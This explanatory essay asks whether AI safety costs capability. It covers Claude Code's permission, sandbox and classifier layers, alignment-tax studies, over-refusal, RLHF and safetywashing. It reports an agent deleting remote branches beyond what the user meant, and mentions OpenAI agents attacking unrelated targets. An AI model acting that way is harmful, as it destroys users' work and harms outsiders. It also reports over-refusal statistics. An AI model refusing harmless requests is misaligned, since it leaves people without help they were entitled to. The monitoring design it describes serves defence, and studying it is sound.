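# Do AI safety and AI capability conflict? Model training, deployment controls and the evidence on each

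## What is the dispute about?

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through misuse, error or actions nobody authorised. AI capability is what those systems can do, and researchers measure it by success on tasks such as repairing a faulty program or proving a theorem. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, work on both, but people disagree about how the two relate. Some hold that safety holds capability back, because a safer model takes longer to build or does less for its users. Others hold that without safety measures, nobody would give a powerful model valuable work, and much of its capability would go unused.

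Both positions sound plausible for AI in general, but they are easier to judge for a particular system because one can see which part a safety measure applies to and how much capability, if any, is lost.

### A coding agent, layer by layer

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. An agent is a model running inside software that lets it take actions. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Claude Code writes, tests and debugs code, edits several files and runs commands to check its work. The same access would let it delete files that a programmer wanted to keep.

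The innermost layer is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful text. With only its weights, a model can output a suggested change to a file but cannot make the change. Safety training further adjusts these numbers so that the model declines harmful requests and does no more than the user asked. This kind of protection is called a model-level safeguard.

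The harness is the software around the weights that connects a model to its work. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (Böckeler, 2026) uses the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" and separates the harness that a vendor builds in from the one that users add for their own projects. A harness includes standing instructions about the project, its conventions and what to leave alone. It also includes tools: the model generates a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and the loop repeats until the job is finished.

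The remaining layers are deployment controls, which are protections outside the model's weights. In the older, manual mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, permissions let the agent read files freely but require it to ask before it edits one or runs a command. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a program can read, change or contact. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* presents it as a way to set those limits in advance, so that the agent can work within them while asking fewer questions. Classifiers are separate AI models that judge the agent's inputs or actions. In Claude Code's newer "auto mode", which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains, a classifier checks each potentially risky action before it runs. The classifier sees the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's commentary, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action.

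Claude Code still asks the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Monitoring happens afterwards, when Anthropic's systems flag some sessions for review. Finally, access rules determine who may use what. A customer's administrators can choose one mode for all their staff or switch auto mode off, and a developer can restrict a whole model to selected customers.

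An accident that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log shows how several of these layers differ. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of a project's code. The agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the copies on the local machine. Safety training against harmful requests would have helped little, since the request was harmless and the agent was trying to carry it out. A sandbox with no network access would have prevented the deletion, but also every legitimate use of the server. A permission prompt would have let the user decide, but users approve 97% of such prompts, by Anthropic's count. The classifier should block the command, because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible, but it also blocks some harmless commands. Each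 layer has a different drawback, and the claim that safety reduces capability could refer to any of them.

### Four claims under one name

The dispute runs together four claims, and a person can accept any of them while rejecting the rest.

One claim is that safety training lowers a model's capability. This claim concerns only the model's weights, and researchers can test it by giving the model the same tasks before and after safety training. They call the loss, if there is one, an alignment tax, though the term also covers the money and time spent on alignment.

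Another is that safety work takes money, staff and time from capability work. That could hold even if safety training did not reduce performance on any task. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He called the delay a significant concession, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes his reason, which is that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects, mostly from the teams that train and run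 its models, and is now moving more than 100 others.

This is very clear evidence that safety work displaces capability work, at least in the short run. But some of the spending would make commercial sense anyway, because the new restricted computing clusters protect Anthropic's model weights and trade secrets from thieves. Investors did not seem to mind either. The shares rose 15.9% that day, although one day's trading in a company that had listed eleven days earlier is weak evidence.

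Others in the dispute claim that deployment controls make capability usable. A test of the model alone cannot settle this, because the claim is about what people do with the model. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a code base) than those who do not. But Anthropic sells the product, and the customers who use it chose to, so they may have been keener users already. Its safety comparison is better controlled. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose than a programmer at work, which may have made them careless. Even so, in this comparison the control that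 interrupts people less also stopped more dangerous commands.

Finally, people disagree about whether making systems safer speeds up or slows down AI development and deployment across the field. Safety research makes systems do what their owners want, which makes them more attractive to deploy and so may speed up the whole field. If real safety is much harder to achieve than it looks, the result could be wide use of systems that only seem safe. The columnist John Thornhill warned of the opposite danger in The Straits Times' *Going faster will only slow AI down* (18 September 2026), arguing that without stronger safeguards, a disaster could delay AI by provoking public fury and heavy-handed regulation.

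The effect of a slowdown also depends on whether safety research needs capable models. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* sets out two hypotheses. The first is that a safety method typically becomes available only once models are strong enough to show the problem or support the solution, so slower capability work means slower safety work. The second is that researchers can do most of the important work with theory and older models, and that further capability mainly adds new risks. Amodei's proposal falls between the two. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*, he thinks extra time is worthwhile only if companies use it to improve their safeguards.

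### Trade-off and complements

Two things trade off when more of one means less of the other. Strictly, the idea applies only at a frontier, the set of combinations where no one can improve both at once with current methods. OpenAI describes one extreme of this frontier, a model that is safe but useless because it refuses everything. A developer at the frontier has to give up some usefulness to become safer, while one who hasn't reached it can improve both.

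*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates two ways to get more safety. Better techniques push the frontier between safety and usefulness outward, so the same sacrifice of usefulness yields more safety. With a larger "safety budget", the developer accepts a greater sacrifice using the techniques it already has. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5 Thinking was both safer and more helpful than the older o3, which fits an outward move, although the two models differed in more than their safety training.

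Redwood Research also warns that companies under pressure from regulators, staff or the public will choose measures that satisfy those people, which may not be the measures that improve safety the most. A company can therefore give up real capability for little added safety.

Two things are complements if each is worth more when there is more of the other. A better engine is worth more in a car with good brakes, because the driver is more willing to use its power. If V is the value a user gets, c is capability and s is the strength of the controls, then c and s are complements when ∂²V/∂c∂s is positive.

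Safety and capability can conflict in one respect and support each other in another. Suppose a firm has 100 programming tasks (the figures are invented). It trusts an AI agent with 60 of them if controls are in place, but otherwise with only the 20 where a mistake would do little harm. The controls sometimes block a harmless action, which makes the agent fail at one in every twenty tasks it would otherwise complete.

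| | No controls, 20 tasks | Controls, 60 tasks | Gain from controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 40% succeed: 8 finished | 38% succeed: 22.8 finished | 14.8 |
| Stronger model | 80% succeed: 16 finished | 76% succeed: 45.6 finished | 29.6 |
| Gain from stronger model | 8 | 22.8 | |

Both rows show the trade-off, since each model succeeds less often per task with controls. Yet the firm gets nearly three times as much finished work with them. Controls and capability are also complements. Moving to the stronger model adds 8 finished tasks without controls and 22.8 with them, and the controls add twice as many finished tasks with the stronger model as with the weaker one.

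The controls help in this example because the firm hands over 60 tasks with them instead of 20 without. They would still increase the number of finished tasks if the firm handed over only 22. But a firm that would hand over all 100 regardless gets 80 successes from the stronger model without controls and 76 with them, so the controls only reduce its output. Some users already choose to work without such controls. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips the permission checks altogether. A less disruptive control might persuade some of these users to accept checks. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks.

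### The argument that conflict is unavoidable

Some people think that better controls cannot remove the conflict between safety and capability, because it follows from what a constraint is. The forum post *There's probably a tradeoff between AI capability and safety* argues that for almost any goal, and almost any agent that achieves it safely, there is another agent that achieves more of it unsafely.

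The mathematics behind this is short. Let A be the set of all agents that a developer could build, S the safe ones among them, and U(a) the amount of the goal that agent a achieves. Then

$$\max_{a \in S} U(a) \le \max_{a \in A} U(a)$$

because every safe agent is also in the larger set. Shrinking the list of candidates can never improve the best one on it.

The best agent overall must do at least as well as the best safe agent, but the post makes the stronger claim that some unsafe agent does better than any safe one. If the best agent overall is safe, it is also the best safe agent, so the stronger claim requires showing that the safety limit rules it out. The post describes this only as "probably true", on definitions of "agent", "goal" and "safely" that its author thinks someone could supply.

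There are practical reasons to expect safety requirements to reduce capability. Testing before release uses staff and computing time that could go into the next model. Some testing also helps capability, since it shows developers what is going wrong, but beyond a certain amount it only takes resources away. An agent works more slowly if it has to wait for a person to understand each plan. Full internet access, money and spare computers make an agent more capable, but also make its failures harder to undo. An agent that obeys the law passes up some actions that would have worked. In each case the owner can choose how much safety to give up for capability, and competitive or desperate owners will want to give up more.

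A trade-off between safety and capability can exist and still matter very little. The alignment tax, meaning what developers give up to make a system safe, can range from zero to infinity. It is infinite if people can build a powerful unsafe system but nobody knows how to build a safe one. People are more likely to accept a tax of 0.1% than one of 80%, even under the same enforcement. A commenter under the forum post located the difficulty in a capability threshold instead, below which every agent is essentially safe and above which more and more agents are unsafe. If so, experience with weak systems will lead people to underestimate how severe the conflict will become.

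The argument also assumes a perfect search and the best agents such a search would find, which does not fit actual deployment well. No developer can search perfectly, and a restriction can help an imperfect search or an imperfect agent. For example, Böckeler recommends restricting coding agents with automatic tests and code checkers because these let an agent correct its mistakes before a person sees them, a benefit an ideal programmer would not need.

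The other assumption matters more. U measures how well an agent does a job it already has, but in practice owners decide which jobs to hand over partly by how safe the agent is. In the invented firm, the stronger model without controls has a higher success rate per task, 80% to 76%, but finishes fewer tasks, 16 to 45.6. If U were redefined as finished work, the inequality would necessarily still hold, but the best arrangement in the table would be the one with controls, and removing the safety limit would gain the firm nothing.

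This reply works only to the extent that owners are more cautious when the danger is greater. Owners respond to how safe an agent seems, and mostly to harm they would suffer themselves. If an agent's mistakes would harm strangers instead, an owner may hand everything over to it, and safety and capability conflict again, this time because the owner's interests differ from everyone else's.

### Who takes which side

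Amodei acknowledges that safety takes time and wants the industry to accept the delay. In his essay of 30 November he described halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued that companies must "slow down enough to navigate it safely". 吕 (2026) reported in *保安全还是保速度*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that by 15 September Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slower pace. The article also records a suspicion that strict standards would benefit the largest companies, which can most easily afford to meet them.

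On 15 September, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, called the choice between speed and safe products "a false choice". *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that remark and a post by Meta's chief executive on the same day. In mid-September, President Donald Trump objected that tighter safety rules could hand China an edge, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026). On 22 September, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reported industry insiders' view that the race between companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

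These people are often answering different questions. Huang was talking about products, and a product can be both good and safe even if making it so delayed its release by six weeks. Zuckerberg came closest to the argument about trust when he wrote that people will not want agents that "don't do what they ask", so AI companies have a strong incentive to align them. That incentive protects customers, but it is much weaker for outsiders, such as the unrelated targets that a group of OpenAI's agents attacked this summer in the episode involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

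## Does safety work on the model cost capability or add to it?

The commercial incentive that Zuckerberg described works best if aligning a model costs its developer little. If safety training made a model much worse at its job, a company would have a reason to skimp on it even while customers complained about disobedient agents. Researchers have been measuring this loss in performance, called the alignment tax, since 2021. The forum post *pop culture alignment research and taxes* traces the idea to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and its popularity to Paul Christiano, who did early work on aligning language models at OpenAI.

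### What the tax consists of

At its simplest, the tax is the score a model loses at equal compute:

$$T = P_{\text{before}} - P_{\text{after}}$$

P_before and P_after are the model's average scores on a set of general tests before and after safety training, with the same computing power for each answer. If T is negative, the model got better. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the tax in much the same way. The measured tax depends heavily on the choice of tests, since a loss of ability in French will not show up on a set of mathematics problems.

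Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, calls this loss the performance tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. He suggests pricing it by asking how much extra computing power the safer model needs to win back the lost score. If it has to produce two answers to every question and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, the extra comes to 30%. (Leike's post gives 40%, apparently because he counts the first answer as well.)

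The development tax covers the staff, computing power and human feedback that alignment requires. Leike's rough guess is that aligning InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. He thinks most of that cost does not depend on model size. The time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to make a trained model safe enough to release. This took about nine months for GPT-3, and by the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could do it in three. He did not expect the shorter delay to last, because stronger models will eventually need alignment methods that nobody has built yet. Kokotajlo (2020) had earlier drawn a similar distinction between performance, cost and date in *Three kinds of competitiveness*.

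How large a tax a developer can accept depends on what the model is for. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a market where customers can easily switch suppliers. But a model that a company uses for its own alignment research doesn't have to compete for customers. If that research would cost 1% of the next system's budget without the tax, a 1,000% tax would raise the cost to only 11%.

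### The early results

The first measurements were fairly reassuring. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) credits Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic with the first study, in 2021, of the "safety tax", the capability a model loses when it is made safer. Askell's team found that mild interventions, such as showing the model examples of good conduct before each conversation, did not harm the performance of large models. In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues, also at Anthropic, trained models of several sizes to be helpful and harmless. The small models got worse at standard language tests, while the largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, stayed level or improved.

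OpenAI's results with InstructGPT the same year were more mixed. According to Leike, the model got worse at some question-answering and translation tests. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training text into the alignment stage. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later study by Lin and colleagues that found losses in translation, reading comprehension and general question answering. The survey defines the tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, which is too strong if Bai's large models did improve.

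### Reasoning models

The evidence became less encouraging in 2025 with *Safety Tax*, a study of reasoning models by Huang, Hu and colleagues. Developers train these language models to write out a long chain of steps before answering, which makes them much better at mathematics and science. The study tested what happens when developers add safety training afterwards.

They trained two versions of s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, each on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. For one version they used DirectRefusal, a dataset they built themselves, in which every answer has the same short reasoning followed by a flat refusal. For the other they used examples from an existing collection called SafeChain, which contain long reasoning about each request. They then tested both versions on three sets of hard mathematics and science questions and on 1,000 harmful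 prompts.

Before safety training, the model averaged 63.40% on the hard questions and gave harmful answers to 60.4% of the harmful prompts. DirectRefusal cut the harmful answers to 0.8%, but the average fell to 32.49%, below the 40.76% that the underlying model scored before reasoning training. With SafeChain, the average fell only to 56.31%, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the prompts. The DirectRefusal training took ten minutes on eight graphics processors, so in Leike's terms its development tax was close to zero, while the drop in the average was a large performance tax.

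Capability work had also made the model less safe. Reasoning training raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4% before the later safety work reduced capability.

Other models had different results. When Huang and colleagues trained the reasoning model LIMO on SafeChain, its score on graduate-level science fell from 49.49% to 41.41%, and its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. A DeepSeek model lost only about one point on the same science test. The SafeChain examples had come from a closely related DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues guessed that a model loses less capability when the training text resembles its own output.

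Xie and colleagues tested that guess on a smaller model, s1.1-7B. They had the model rephrase each example refusal in its own words, kept the original wording wherever a rewrite was rambling or included comments on the task, and then trained the model on the resulting examples. Training on the original DirectRefusal examples lowered the model's average on four reasoning tests from 57.8% to 18.5%, while training on the rewritten ones lowered it only to 48.7%. The model gave safe answers to an average of 96.3% of harmful prompts after training on the rewritten examples, compared with 99.5% after training on the originals. Rewriting helped much less with a third dataset, STAR-1, where it raised the reasoning average from 40.7% to 44.1%.

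Xie and colleagues also found that as few as ten examples were enough to produce refusals. They infer that the model already knows how to recognise harmful requests, and that safety training mostly activates this knowledge. If they are right, a large part of the capability loss reported in *Safety Tax* came from making the model imitate prose unlike its own for five passes through the data, and only some of it from teaching refusal. But the model still lost nine points when trained on the rewritten examples.

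Reasoning does not always make a model less safe. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a comparison of 32 models by researchers at Huawei, found that the three safest were all reasoning models, including two open models from OpenAI. It also suggests that later training stages can erode safety. Both findings fit the idea that how a model is trained, and in what order, matters more than any general conflict between reasoning and refusing. Huang and colleagues say that their two-stage procedure simplifies what a company does.

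### Taking the conflict out of the update

Several groups have tried to reduce the alignment tax, the capability a model loses through safety training, by changing the mathematics of training. Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps, each computed from a gradient, which is a list giving the rate at which the model's error would grow if each weight increased. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction to reduce the error. The model can lose capability when a step that reduces its error on safety examples increases its error on other tasks.

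The method of Sun, Zhang and colleagues removes the part of the safety step that does this:

1. Take small samples of general tasks, for example 200 on helpfulness and 200 on truthfulness, and compute the gradient for each sample.
2. Turn these gradients into a set of perpendicular directions, U, that covers them all. These are the directions that general ability depends on, as far as the samples can show.
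3. Compute the gradient for the safety examples, g.
4. Subtract the part of g that lies along U, and use what is left for the update:

$$\tilde{g} = g - U(U^{\top}g)$$

5. Recompute U every few steps, because the directions shift as the weights change.

Suppose a model has only two weights, with a gradient of (1, 0) for general tasks and (−3, 4) for safety. Only the first weight affects general ability. An ordinary safety step would raise that weight and increase the general error by 3 for each unit of step size. Subtracting the conflicting part of the safety gradient leaves (0, 4), so the step changes only the second weight and general ability stays the same, at least for small steps. Safety still improves, but protecting general ability slows the improvement from 25 to 16 per unit of step size.

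On Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, ordinary two-stage safety training lowered the score on an instruction-following test from 64.33% to 51.94%. With the projection, the score fell only to 63.96%, but the average on four safety tests was slightly lower, at 87.8% against 88.4% with ordinary training. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was also lower, at 70.64% against 72.14% with ordinary training and 73.50% before any safety training. The method also takes longer. Sun, Zhang and colleagues report that single-stage training took 2 hours 56 minutes with the projection and 1 hour 49 minutes without it.

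The samples protect only the abilities they cover. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues used helpfulness examples alone, the model lost much of its accuracy on short factual questions. Truthfulness examples alone restored that accuracy but left the model weaker at following instructions. An ability that nobody thought to sample could decline unnoticed.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, subtract the overlap only when the safety step would harm reasoning. If the two gradients point in compatible directions, they leave the step unchanged, so safety training can also improve reasoning. They tested this on models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters and write in their abstract that it effectively eliminates the tax. The results are good but don't quite support that claim. The average on mathematics, coding and knowledge tests rose slightly for the 1.5B and 14B models but fell from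 65.50% to 64.82% for the 7B model, whose score on one coding test dropped by six points. The largest model, DeepSeek's R1, fell from 86.63% to 85.29% on MMLU, and the main results include no mathematics or coding scores for it.

A related method works on what passes through the model's layers. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, run 1,000 general examples through the model and record the inputs to each layer, K. A layer with weights W turns these into WK. Safety training may then change W only by an amount Δ for which ΔK is zero, because

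$$(W + \Delta)K = WK + \Delta K = WK$$

and the layer treats those examples exactly as before. In practice ΔK is only close to zero. Most scores moved by less than one point, and the largest loss was about three points, on an instruction-following test. The number of examples works as a dial. With more of them, the model keeps more of its general ability but gains less safety, because fewer changes to the weights remain permissible.

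### SafeSteer, and a failed repeat

Li, An and colleagues (2026) argue in *SafeSteer* that refusing depends on a small number of word fragments, so safety training should leave the rest of the vocabulary alone. They first compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusal. Adding that direction to the model's activity produces a "teacher" that refuses everything, even a request for a recipe. They compare the teacher's word choices with the original model's to find the 50 fragments that the refusal direction boosts most. They then train the original model on 100 harmful requests, correcting it only on those fragments.

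They tested this and several rival methods on four open models. Each cell below gives the average score on five general tests, then the average attack success rate on seven safety tests. NSPO is Niu and colleagues' method, and W-DOOR is an older method that uses preferences to train refusals.

| Model | Before | NSPO | W-DOOR | SafeSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71.68 / 2.87% | 71.42 / 1.18% | 48.00 / 2.78% | 71.39 / 0.91% |
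| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.90 / 4.59% | 68.86 / 4.68% | 54.21 / 8.93% | 69.17 / 1.48% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.61 / 5.26% | 63.21 / 5.35% | 34.04 / 3.50% | 62.86 / 4.06% |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.64 / 3.75% | 63.08 / 3.75% | 37.82 / 3.67% | 63.18 / 3.54% |

SafeSteer lowered the first model's score by 0.29 points, while W-DOOR lowered the third model's by almost half. W-DOOR made Qwen2.5-7B both less capable and less safe. The capability loss therefore depends heavily on the method, and a large measured loss may only mean that the method was bad.

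NSPO did poorly in this comparison because it preserved the models' abilities but made three of the four no safer. Any method that barely changes a model will preserve most of its abilities. Niu and colleagues had reported large safety gains for two of these models in their own tests.

There is also reason to doubt the W-DOOR figures. On a test of school mathematics, Niu and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B scored 71.11% after W-DOOR training, while Li and colleagues reported 1.44% for the same model and method. A gap that large suggests a fault in one team's training run or scoring, and it should lower confidence in the 34.04 figure as well. Each team sets up the rival methods it compares with its own, and has little reason to spend weeks making them work.

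Apart from one run on DeepSeek's R1, the experiments on shrinking the tax were limited to open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the four models in the table were already fairly safe at the start. Bai's early results suggest that larger models lose less, but a trend among models from 2022 is weak evidence about those on sale now. Large developers can also spread safety examples throughout training instead of adding them at the end. DeepSeek has said that its last stage of training for R1 aimed both to make the model more harmless and to refine its reasoning.

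### Over-refusal

Tests of mathematics and coding miss one of the most common costs of safety training, because they contain nothing a model would want to refuse. Over-refusal means turning down a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Someone who asks how to kill a Python process wants to stop a computer program, but a badly trained model may react to the word "kill". To the user, a model that could answer and won't is no better than one that can't. (Classifiers outside the model raise false alarms too, but those come from a separate system.)

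Training on refusals naturally leads a model to refuse harmless requests too. If every example that mentions a poison ends in a refusal, the model can score perfectly by refusing whenever the word appears, because no example shows it a question about poison that it should answer.

Sun, Liu and colleagues measured over-refusal on three sets of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts. Their 7B model refused 4.67% of these prompts before their safety training and 47.67% after it. They then added harmless prompts to the training data and rewarded the model for checking each one, judging it safe and giving a useful answer. This cut refusals to 22.33%, still nearly five times the original rate, and lowered the average safety score from 98.99% to 96.05%. With SafeChain, the over-refusal rate was only 2%, but the safety score was also much lower, at 59.32%.

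The version that refused 47.67% of harmless prompts has safety scores that match those in the paper's main comparison, where the 7B model kept almost all of its mathematics and coding ability. The model that lost almost no measured ability therefore also seems to have refused nearly half of these borderline requests. The prompts were chosen to be difficult, so an ordinary user would see far fewer refusals, but a nurse or a security researcher might see many.

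Customers can respond to safety restrictions by switching to another product. Leike gives the example of DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator whose cautious launch restrictions hindered some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and became more widely used, though Leike notes that the products also differed in other ways.

In August 2025 OpenAI introduced a training method called safe completions with GPT-5. Under the older approach, the model judged whether a request was acceptable and then either complied in full or refused. That works badly for questions with both good and bad uses. For example, a nurse and a murderer might use the same words to ask how a poison acts on the body. The new training judges the answer instead. It penalises answers that break the safety rules, more heavily if the content is more dangerous, and rewards the most helpful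 of the safe answers. A model can then explain the symptoms and the treatment but leave out the dose. If it has to refuse, it earns a better score by giving its reasons and suggesting a safe alternative.

Besides comparing GPT-5 Thinking with o3, OpenAI ran controlled experiments on the two training methods. It reported that safe completions made the model considerably more helpful, as well as safer on questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and that the remaining failures were less severe. OpenAI was evaluating its own method, but the result makes sense. A model that must either comply fully or refuse can't give the useful answers in between, so allowing those answers can improve both safety and helpfulness.

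### RLHF as safety work and as a product

Some people worry that safety training makes models worse. Some in AI safety have the opposite worry, that their field has made models better and so brought dangerous AI closer.

Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People choose the answer they prefer from each pair, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. Training then adjusts the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Christiano and others developed the method partly because what people want is hard to write down but easier to recognise. OpenAI used it to make InstructGPT and later ChatGPT.

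Alignment training made the models much more useful. Leike reports that people preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which was about 135 times bigger. If the tests had measured what users wanted, the alignment tax would have been well below zero. A model fresh from pretraining continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Teaching it to help is alignment work, and it is also most of what made the technology something people would pay for.

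Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought researchers needed to get the simplest workable method running before they could study harder problems, such as what to do when people cannot tell whether an answer is good. He also thought the work had little effect on the pace of AI, because companies could have got much of the commercial benefit by training models to imitate good answers, and someone would have developed RLHF soon anyway. He thought holding it back might have been dangerous, because people would have underestimated existing models and then been surprised by a sudden jump in capability.

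Critics such as Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that ChatGPT's success drew in so much money and so many competitors that the harm outweighed anything safety researchers learned from it. Another objection is that some safety research has to happen in sequence, because each step depends on the result of the last, and extra staff cannot speed it up much. A project that brings dangerous systems forward by a year therefore takes a year away from this research, even if it yields two units of safety progress for each unit of capability progress.

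Christiano's claim that RLHF was coming anyway is hard to test. Anthropic and DeepMind quickly built assistants in a similar way, which gives it some support. But both companies employed safety researchers who knew the early work on RLHF, so they don't show what would have happened without that work. There is stronger evidence that alignment training made the product much more useful, since people preferred a model with this training to one 135 times larger without it.

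### Capability externalities and the negative tax

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika use "capability externality" to mean the general capability that safety research adds as a by-product. They want researchers to judge a project by how much it improves safety relative to capability, and to prefer projects that leave capability roughly unchanged. A method that makes a model 10% safer and 10% more capable would have little value by this measure, since ordinary progress might have produced both gains.

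Others see the same by-product as good news. The forum wiki's entry on the alignment tax had described a tax of zero as the best case. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, posted in September 2024, discusses the possibility that the tax could fall below zero. If aligned models are better, a company will align them even if no law requires it and the company doesn't care about safety, and the competitive pressure that worried Leike will favor alignment.

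The same result can be both a negative tax and a capability externality. When T is −5, the model has gained five points from safety training. Someone who fears that companies will skip safety training would welcome that gain, but someone who fears that AI is advancing too fast would not. Which fear is better founded depends on the kind of safety work. If a technique is essential for preventing serious harm, the added capability may be worth accepting to get every company to use it. If companies would have adopted it anyway for the extra performance, safety researchers have mainly helped them improve their products.

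### Do safety tests measure safety?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace these arguments with measurements. They thought that many tests presented as measures of safety might measure capability instead. If so, a company could train a bigger model, see its "safety" scores rise and announce progress on safety, which they call safetywashing.

Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability tests, such as mathematics, reading and medical questions. Models that do well on one usually do well on the others. The researchers used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most. This combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation between the models, and each model's position on it served as its capability score. The researchers then ranked the same models on each safety test,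 scored so that higher always meant safer, and compared that ranking with the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means that the two orders are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that they are reversed, with the most capable model the least safe. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
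| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising strong models) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get round its refusals | −31.4% |
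| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the tests examined closely tracked capability. For comparison, capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so by this measure TruthfulQA is more closely related to general ability than many tests designed to measure it. On the moral tests, more capable models were better at recognising what is right, but in these results they were also more inclined to flatter the user.

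A safety measure can track capability because of how it is calculated. Calibration is the match between how sure a model is and how often it is right, and it matters for safety because people need to know when to distrust an answer. If one model is 50% sure of every answer and right half the time, and another is 90% sure and right nine times in ten, both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, a popular measure in which lower is better, adds a term for uncertainty to the calibration error, so the first model scores 0.25 and the second 0.09 on the formula Ren and colleagues use. Across language models, results on the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for the calibration error alone.

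The study ranks different models against each other rather than measuring one model before and after safety training. TruthfulQA scores rise with capability across models, but a particular technique could still make one model more truthful without making it more capable. Ren and colleagues recognize this, but think that researchers rarely stick to fair comparisons once a test becomes popular. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and some of the correlations may have changed since. The paper's conclusion that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide for research goes further than its evidence. The correlations show that existing alignment tests are poor at separating alignment from capability. They provide little evidence about whether the problems that alignment theorists worry about are real, especially since those problems concern systems that did not exist yet.

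The table does help identify which safety work risks speeding up capability. Training a model to give answers that people prefer improves something closely tied to general ability, which fits the history of RLHF. Resistance to jailbreaks did not increase with capability in these models, so a developer who wants it has to work on it directly. This kind of training also produced the biggest losses in reasoning models and the most over-refusal. Companies therefore often have the weakest commercial reason to do the safety work that is least likely to speed up the field.

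## Is safety a property of the model or of the system around it?

Safety training changes the model's weights. A developer who relies on it assumes that a model can be made safe before anyone knows what people will use it for. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that this is impossible for most kinds of misuse. They think developers who try will spoil legitimate uses without stopping the people they are worried about.

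### The argument from context

Their main example is phishing, in which an email tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to look at a document, as an honest email from a manager could. The harm is in the attachment, which a criminal has no reason to show the model when asking it to write the email.

Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

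1. Whether a piece of text or code does harm usually depends on what someone does with it.
2. The model often can't see the facts that settle this, and an attacker can choose not to reveal them.
3. The honest request and the criminal one therefore look the same to the model, which has to treat them the same way.
4. If it refuses both, honest users lose something useful. If it helps both, the attack goes ahead.
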